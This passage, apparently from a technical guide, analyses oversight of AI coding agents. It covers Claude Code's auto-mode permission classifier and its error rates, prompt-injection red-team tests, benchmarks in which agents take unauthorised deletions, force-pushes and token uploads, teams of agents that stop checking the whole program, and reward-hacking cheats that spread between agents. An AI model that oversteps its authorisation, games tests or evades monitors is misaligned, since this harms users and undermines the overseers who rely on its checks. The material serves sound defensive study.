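Choosing among finished attempts also can't help when all of them fail, as happened on about 70 of the 500 tasks in the OpenHands test. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) points out that a critic scoring only complete trajectories can't guide the actions within them. Its system scores the agent's proposed action and, if the score suggests a comparison is worthwhile, compares that action with alternatives before running any of them. Zainullina and colleagues' critic did much the same at every step, and combining this with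 a choice among ten attempts raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 37.6% to 44.1%.

A critic can choose among proposed actions before any of them runs, even where the system can't undo an action. Zainullina and colleagues note that software containers, the isolated environments many coding agents work in, can't be reliably saved and restored partway through a run because background processes may not survive. The system can start a fresh container for each complete attempt, but it can't return to an earlier step and try a different command. On a developer's own machine, there may be no spare copy of the environment.

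## A classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's commands

When an agent works on a developer's own machine, deleting a file or leaking a password may be irreversible, so any check has to come before the action runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the developer for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. People who approve requests all day stop reading them, which the company calls approval fatigue. Other users switched the requests off.

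In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a language model acting as a classifier allows or blocks each proposed action. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

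The monitor mainly targets agents that try to help but go further than the user wanted or misjudge what their actions will affect. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The same check applies when text planted in a file or web page has hijacked the agent (prompt injection).

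### Which actions the classifier checks

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, and only the last one involves the classifier.

| Tier | Actions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, other tools that can't change anything, and actions the user has approved in advance | Allowed |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Allowed |
| 3 | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project | Classifier decides |

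The second tier keeps ordinary coding fast, and developers can review the edits later through version control. Edits to some sensitive project files, such as the settings that control Claude Code itself, now go to the classifier instead, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists these files. Auto mode also suspends broad advance approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

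### What the classifier sees

The original classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed everything else the agent had written, so that a claim such as "the user already approved this" couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Anthropic also removed the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually enter through them. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

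Hiding the results deprives the classifier of information it needs to judge some commands. If an agent looks up a list of jobs and then cancels one by its number, the classifier receives the number but not the list, so it can't determine whose job it is or whether the agent invented the number.

Anthropic tested two alternative inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at recognising overeager actions, but the test added both at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

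A monitor that ignores the agent's reasoning can catch a harmful action even if the reasoning looks innocent, but it can't catch a harmful intention behind an innocent-looking action. Monitors that read the reasoning can catch such an intention, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Since March, Anthropic has restored some of the classifier's context, but not the raw results. According to its documentation, the classifier now also reads the project's standing instructions, which developers keep in a file called CLAUDE.md. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, so this information comes from a program that the agent doesn't control.

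### Two stages and their errors

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model is given the same material again and reasons before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

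| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch overeager actions that the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the harmless actions flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones. It therefore distinguishes the two kinds well, but it also lets through some overeager actions that the first stage had stopped.

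The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. A rate of 17% is about nine of 52 actions, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and so leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the prompt, but found no version that helped more than it harmed.

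### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose one checked call in 1,000 is dangerous. Anthropic doesn't publish the true figure. Applied to 100,000 calls, the rates above give:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls blocked, out of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless calls blocked, out of 99,900 | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 1.1% | 17% |

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, five of every six blocked calls are harmless. Uncertainty about the miss rate barely changes this share. Justified blocks would make up 19% of the total if the true miss rate were 9%, and 15% if it were 30%. About one call in 210 would have to be dangerous for half the blocks to be justified.

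At this base rate, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each extra dangerous call it lets through. If each false alarm took ten seconds to handle, that would save a little over two hours per extra miss. This is worthwhile if the typical dangerous call deletes a file that a backup can restore, but not if it wipes a customer database.

At 0.4% per call, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 200 checked calls is:

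1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55%

With the first stage alone, a session of that length would have about 17 false alarms. The calculation treats calls as independent, but an agent that retries a blocked action may be blocked again for the same reason. False alarms are therefore likely to cluster, so more sessions would have none and a few would have several.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions. The article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But by the same arithmetic, false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 checked calls, so the figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified.

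### What happens after a block

The session continues after a blocked action. In the March design, the agent received the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the decision. If the classifier blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stopped the agent and asked the user. These limits prevent an agent from trying indefinitely to do something the user wouldn't want.

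The second stage makes the limit of 20 workable. An agent doing only harmless work would reach it after about 235 checked calls on average at a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. Anthropic writes that a false alarm requires a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way, but gives no figure for how often this succeeds.

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the classifier in most sessions since version 2.1.208 scores the severity of an action without writing an explanation. A blocked agent therefore sees only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" and must work out for itself what was wrong. In the *Actionable Hallucination Detection* experiments, generic blocks caused agents to drop correct parameters along with wrong ones, while specific feedback largely avoided this. Anthropic has not published a comparison of its block messages with and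 without explanations.

The other change affects unattended runs, where nobody is there to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so a series of mistaken blocks no longer loses hours of work. But the agent may then work for hours without being able to take an action the task requires.

An approval system can also let a command run before deciding whether to block it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, uses a harness that rolls back any command the approver blocks and returns the reason to the agent. This works only for effects the system can undo.

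### People clicking through requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The classifier judged the same commands. The published figures give the following counts, some of them by subtraction:

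| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers to the classifier would have helped little, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate did not change. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of the early group missed the command.

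The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A developer guarding a company's live database would probably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment did not test the questions of consent that are hardest for the classifier. Anthropic reports no false alarm rates from this experiment, which matter because a reviewer can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

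Still, the experiment is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, which had reached 97% by August. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in each group, which would change the percentages even if the classifier had no effect.

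### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also commissioned tests from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

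Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the test shows very little about what auto mode added.

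### A stress test with unclear authorisation

The first independent evaluation found much worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. The agent had to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or clean up stored files or old branches. A language model checked each of the agent's 253 changes against the benchmark's list of items the agent was allowed to change, and its judgements agreed well with a human's on a sample of 50.

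Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised changes and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed by the classifier | Never sent to the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 27 | 64 (misses) | 51 (misses) | 142 |
| Authorised | 22 (false alarms) | 47 | 42 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 111 | 93 | 253 |

The actions that never reached the classifier were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows in its second tier. They account for 51 of the 115 misses. Excluding them lowers the miss rate only to 70% and raises the false alarm rate to 32%. The classifier therefore blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so in this test it was no more likely to block an action because it was unauthorised.

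Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between their 81% and Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the gap to the different workloads. An employee or a later reviewer had thought each of Anthropic's 52 actions went too far. In the benchmark, an unauthorised action often differs from an authorised one only in whose file it deletes.

The false alarm rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 10,000 calls came from ordinary work and were mostly obviously harmless, while every action in the benchmark changed something. When the tasks moved from a development system to a live one, the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%, but the classifier still missed 75% of the unauthorised actions.

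An operator's miss rate will probably differ from both of these figures. The 81% comes from a benchmark with artificial systems and deliberately ambiguous requests, so it does not estimate the miss rate in everyday use. But developers do write vague requests, and Anthropic also links its misses to cases where it was unclear whether the user had consented.

### Telling the monitor what the user allows

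Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain many of these errors in a follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own automatic checker. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user hadn't stated that limit.

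The agents proposed 143 unauthorised actions. In 132 of them, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result, so a checker could have applied it only by guessing.

The team then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the user meant, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The table gives percentages.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
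|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold can't do. The sentences were always complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answers, but a developer's own instructions would often be incomplete and incorrect.

The figures for Claude Code are based on only 24 unauthorised actions and vary between runs. Under the original requests, its checker missed 13 of the 24 the first time, then 10 and 16 when the team repeated the decisions.

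A stronger model did not help much while the rule was still missing. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many actions with a stronger model as with the original. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused all the second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

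Yang and colleagues also tested Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the checker, using a common procedure with several models. Under the original requests, the miss rate was about the same with the results shown (62%) as with them hidden (58%). When the request stated the limits, showing the results reduced misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for jobs cancelled by number, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. Tool results show who owns a job, but this helps only if the checker also has the information that ownership matters.

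These tests included no planted instructions in the checker's input, so they measure the benefit of showing it tool results but not the risk. Giving the checker a few verified facts, such as the owner of a job, might bring much of the benefit with less risk. Claude Code already does this for unsaved work.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed a single unauthorised action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to save notes to a memory file, was denied, and left tasks unfinished. A block can therefore set an agent back by much more than one retry.

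### What the monitor replaces

Whether auto mode makes a developer safer depends on what the developer used before. In the August experiment, the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier approved 11%. With permission requests off, every dangerous command runs, so even a monitor that misses 30% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests off.

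A reviewer would have to catch more than 89% of the commands in that experiment to do better than the classifier. Some developers who read every request closely may manage this, but no study here measured them. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews each action carefully. Such a developer would also lose the chance to refuse edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't check.

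Carefully reviewing every request is rarely realistic, though. At ten seconds each, reading 100,000 requests would take about 278 hours, and if one in 1,000 were dangerous, only 100 of them would be. A team that intends to review every request but ends up approving them without careful reading should compare auto mode with what it actually does.

The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how many commands the agent runs. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, and one engineer quoted in the article lets agents run overnight. On the August figures, a developer who switched from approving commands out of habit to auto mode could run about eight times as many equally risky commands before the same number of dangerous ones got through. A developer who had been catching 95% of dangerous commands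 would reach that number after less than half as many commands as before.

Developers can combine the classifier with fixed rules and human review. In Claude Code, a "deny" rule blocks a given command before it reaches the classifier, and an "ask" rule always sends it to a person. A deny rule is ordinary code, so it can't misinterpret a user's consent, but it covers only the commands its author thought of. Engineers at the robotics company Nuro use deny rules to forbid the most dangerous commands. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who switches out of auto mode to check each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

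This saves human attention for the few decisions that most need it, but people may not read the requests even when they are rarer. The testers who had seen the fewest requests still approved about five in six dangerous commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably rejected over preferences, not danger, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they can see what the agent is trying to do.

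## Supervisory roles in teams of agents

An approval classifier judges one action at a time, but a team of agents can fail even when every action looks acceptable. Suppose the kettle shop gives identity checks, order lookups and payments to three agents. The shop can still refund the wrong order even if each agent does its own part correctly, because none of them compares the payment with the complaint. A developer can give one agent a supervisory role to catch such errors, but the evidence suggests that many of these roles make little difference.

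### Teams that stop checking the whole

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams of Claude agents did better than a single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause and tested remedies.

In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. Treating just 27 patients would cost:

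(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

No program could meet both targets, so the experiment measured which one the agents gave up. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program treats.

In a second task, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90. Half of the articles were misinformation, and these tended to attract the most views. The safety score is the share of recommended articles that are accurate.

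Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared their files but could not message one another. The table shows how many percentage points higher a single agent and modified versions of the team scored on safety than this basic team.

| Task and model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
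|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sepsis, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Sepsis, Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sepsis, all five models | 24.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| News, all five models | 12.4 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

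The basic team did worse than a single agent with every model, but the size of the gap is hard to predict. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news (3 points).

### Which roles helped

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager also wrote a safety document, which was a specification for the whole system. Together, the lead and the document closed the gap on the sepsis task for every model except Opus 4.7. On the news task they closed about two thirds of it, and the lead alone added only 1.5 points. The paper's summary describes these remedies as effective at restoring single-agent behaviour, which overstates the news results.

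A team can also raise its safety score by being too cautious. For example, a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but saves no money. With both remedies, the Mythos Preview team scored about 25 points higher than the single agent it was supposed to match, so it was probably more cautious than the researchers intended.

Group chat nearly closed the sepsis gap for Mythos Preview but did nothing for Opus 4.6, and its average effect on sepsis could be due to chance. The researchers also tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another and the manager reviewing everyone, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None of these six versions reliably closed the gap, possibly because reviewers approved modules one at a time, when there may not yet have been a complete program to run.

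Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either, nor did telling coders to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead, by contrast, was a single named agent with permission to fix other agents' work.

A supervisor's authority matters because a team can work around an agent that can only object. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consulting firm, some agents refused to help with harmful proposals, and the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposals without them. Srinivasan and colleagues added an ethics lead with authority over such a team. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

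### Diffusion of responsibility

To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harmful results, and whether any had tried to fix them. The basic teams generally tested less than single agents did, although any of their nine agents could have run the test. On average, an agent noticed harm in 27% of the basic teams' sepsis runs and 7% of their news runs. When agents in teams did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

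The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for when each bystander leaves an emergency to the others. It can happen without bad intentions. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, so a coding agent assigned one module may treat a fault elsewhere as outside its task.

Diffusion of responsibility accounts for the sepsis results much better than the news results. Among sepsis runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the single agent's advantage shrinks from 24.1 points to 3.9. On the news task it shrinks only from 12.4 to 10.4. The sepsis figure may overstate the effect, because the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, which limits this bias but doesn't remove it.

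The safety document did not lead agents to test more often. The researchers infer that it instead made each coder more cautious, which may be why it added to the effect of the safety lead.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that 72% of the failed runs it studied contained evidence against the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failed runs. In 44 runs, a verifier approved the error. These errors included 16 fabrications, 16 wrong decisions and 6 faulty handoffs between agents. To catch them, a verifier would have needed to trace a claim to its source, inspect the current state of the environment or reread the user's request, depending on the error.

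### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a team, a supervisor's verdict on one agent can influence the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions, mostly using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit a correct program that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent made its program return the expected wrong answer.

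Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. As a verifier, this check rejected every correct program and accepted every cheat.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because some problems may be easier to cheat on. Agents on those problems would see more cheats and cheat more often themselves.

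A more controlled experiment put either no accepted cheats or one into the record. With gpt-5.6-luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record held none and 96% when it held one. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. The 44% rate for gpt-5.6-luna is probably so high because the agents read a sentence explaining that programs were accepted if they passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents who read that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it.

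Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But resistance to copying cheats may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What a miss costs in a team

A cheat can still influence teammates who read it after it has been caught, because it shows them how to pass the faulty test. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats (34%) cheated too.

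Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. The audit result fits this conclusion better than the reviewer result does, since the 34% cheating rate after a rejection is far below the rates after an acceptance. The reviewer experiment also did not test removing rejected cheats from the record, so some of the 34% might have cheated anyway.

Suppose one agent in a team of ten cheats and the other nine read its program. At the rates in the audit experiment, about 8.6 of the nine would copy the cheat if the verifier had accepted it, and about 6.1 would still copy it if an audit reversed the acceptance before they read the program. The verifier would probably miss the copies too, because they exploit the same weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for a verifier's net value, the loss from accepting a wrong result should therefore include the loss from later copies.

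False alarms can also encourage cheating. Of the agents shown a record of six honest teammates failing the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those shown an empty record.

Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted. When the record had no labels and agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, though the experiments did not include this.

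An accepted cheat had little influence on new agents. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Cheating can also distort a coordinator's decisions. Hu and colleagues report that it can lead a system to assign more tasks to the agents that cheat, and that selecting among several candidates does not always remove cheats. A coordinator that assigns work according to past scores should therefore check that the scores reflect real solutions.

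### A supervisor that waits for a trigger

Lin and colleagues used SupervisorAgent to oversee a manager and the search agents it sends out. This cut token use on GAIA by 29.68%, while success stayed at 50.91%. On GAIA, rules trigger SupervisorAgent after an error, after five identical tool calls in a row, at every eighth step, or when a tool returns more than 3,000 characters. It also condenses the reports that search agents send back to the manager.

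Much of the saving came from shortening long material. Without that function, token use fell by only 16%. Success dropped to 47.88% without error correction and to 48.48% without guidance. These drops amount to five and four tasks out of 165, so they could be due to chance. The 29.68% saving already accounts for the supervisor's own tokens, but the average task took 37% longer (321 seconds instead of 234).

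The token savings also depend on the system used for comparison. On 30 demanding GAIA tasks, SupervisorAgent used 37% fewer tokens than the existing supervisor in another framework, AWorld, but 45% more than AWorld with no supervisor. It solved 11 tasks, compared with 9 for the existing supervisor and 7 for AWorld alone.

Lin and colleagues limit SupervisorAgent to two pieces of guidance per subtask, so that it can't argue indefinitely with an agent that doesn't respond. They list three kinds of failure:

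- It can lose or invent details when it condenses very long material, such as outputs of more than 200,000 characters.
- Its guidance may be poor or may fail to get an agent out of a loop.
- Weak models make so many basic errors that they trigger it constantly, while strong models may make subtle errors that never trigger it.

Plausible wrong answers are a growing problem as agents improve, because a rule that looks for error messages can't detect them. Condensing material can also remove useful clues. The developers found that page structure and signs of missing text helped agents navigate, and that removing too much of this "noise" lowered performance. Success fell by 1.25 points on a set of basic Python problems and by 1.28 points on a reading test.

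In one published example, the question was about a story on a dog harness company's website. The supervised agent was paging through the company's blog when SupervisorAgent told it to search instead. The agent then found the answer, "bacon", while the unsupervised system gave up. But the unsupervised system had been searching a different company's website, so the guidance can't explain the whole difference.

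Choosing when to intervene doesn't improve a supervisor's judgement. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar monitor that reviews each step after an error appears. An early version also asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The developers moved most of this check into ordinary code and let the agent resubmit once after a veto.

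### When a central coordinator helps

A coordinator can plan the work as well as check it, and whether this helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. In a centralised team, one agent assigns the work and checks the results before combining them. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. The table gives approximate success rates in percent.

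| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Business software | 63 | 62 | 56 |
| Web research | 32 | 32 | 21 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Software repair | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Terminal work | 34 | 28 | 35 |

Centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six types of task, but they clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis. On most of the others, the coordinator seems to have recovered some of the performance lost by dividing up the work. The results for software repair and terminal work are less certain, because each combination covered only 20 tasks.

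Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. The extra messages used up the team's computing budget, which was the same for every design.

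Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of failed tasks. Single agents failed about 55% of the tasks, so no team could have failed twice as often. Averaged over the six benchmarks, independent teams failed about 1.14 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams about 1.03 times as often. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification figure had no significant effect on success.

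Extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, which is a failure rate of about 55% in the break-even rule. A higher failure rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents solved only about a third of the financial, web research and terminal tasks, and a coordinator helped only with the financial ones. The models date from 2025, and stronger agents will pass the 45% mark on more tasks.

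Where a coordinator makes sense, it may not need the best model. In a test on web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weaker coordinator did better than those with a strong coordinator and weaker workers. This held for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

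## How to test a supervisor before switching it on

A coordinator that helps with financial analysis can ruin a Minecraft plan, and a critic that leaves one agent unharmed can cost another 26 points. Developers therefore have to test a supervisor on their own agent and their own tasks. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. A sound pilot has five steps:

1. Define success, and choose a grader that is independent of the supervisor.
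2. Run the same tasks with and without the supervisor, from the same starting states.
3. Count the recoveries (failures that now succeed) and the disruptions (successes that now fail).
4. Record uptake, cost and delay.
5. Before the first run, fix the number of tasks and the results that will lead to switching the supervisor on or dropping it.

### Defining the outcome

In the kettle shop, success means that the payment system holds one $40 refund to the right card and that nothing else in the database has changed. A program that reads this final state usually grades better than a language model. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 computer tasks that people had also graded, using the same checklist for both. The program's grade matched the human grade on 113 tasks, and the model's matched on 95.

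Grading programs also make mistakes, so *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine failures, correct results that the grader rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases before examining the agent's errors. A developer can do the same for the tasks whose outcome changed in a pilot, since there are usually few enough to read in full.

The result of the test can depend on the definition of success. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* regraded runs by a GPT-5 agent on WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks. The benchmark's own grader passed 90.6% of the runs, a failure rate of about 9%. The paper's stricter verifier passed 71.0%, a failure rate of 29%. If its recovery and disruption rates stayed the same, a supervisor with a break-even failure rate of 24% would do harm at 9% and help at 29%.

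The supervisor can't also be the grader, because an agent that revises its work until the supervisor accepts it will score well with that supervisor whether or not the work has improved.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the tasks whose outcome changed between the two runs, because tasks that succeed in both or fail in both provide no evidence about which version is better. If the supervisor makes no difference, each changed task is equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

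*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method, tested on 20 tasks, fixes eight failures and breaks one success. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 0.039. The calculation excludes the other 11 tasks, whose outcomes didn't change. For Tanveer's results, the same method gives p = 0.0005 for twelve repairs and no damage, and p = 0.146 for nine repairs and three cases of damage.

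The factor of two makes the test two-sided, so it can detect harm as well as benefit. Vasudev and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for their gain on ALFWorld, but they used a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.028.

The next table shows how uneven the split has to be before p falls below 0.05.

| Tasks whose outcome changed | Least uneven split with p < 0.05 | Net change in a 50-task pilot |
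|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 12 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 16 points |
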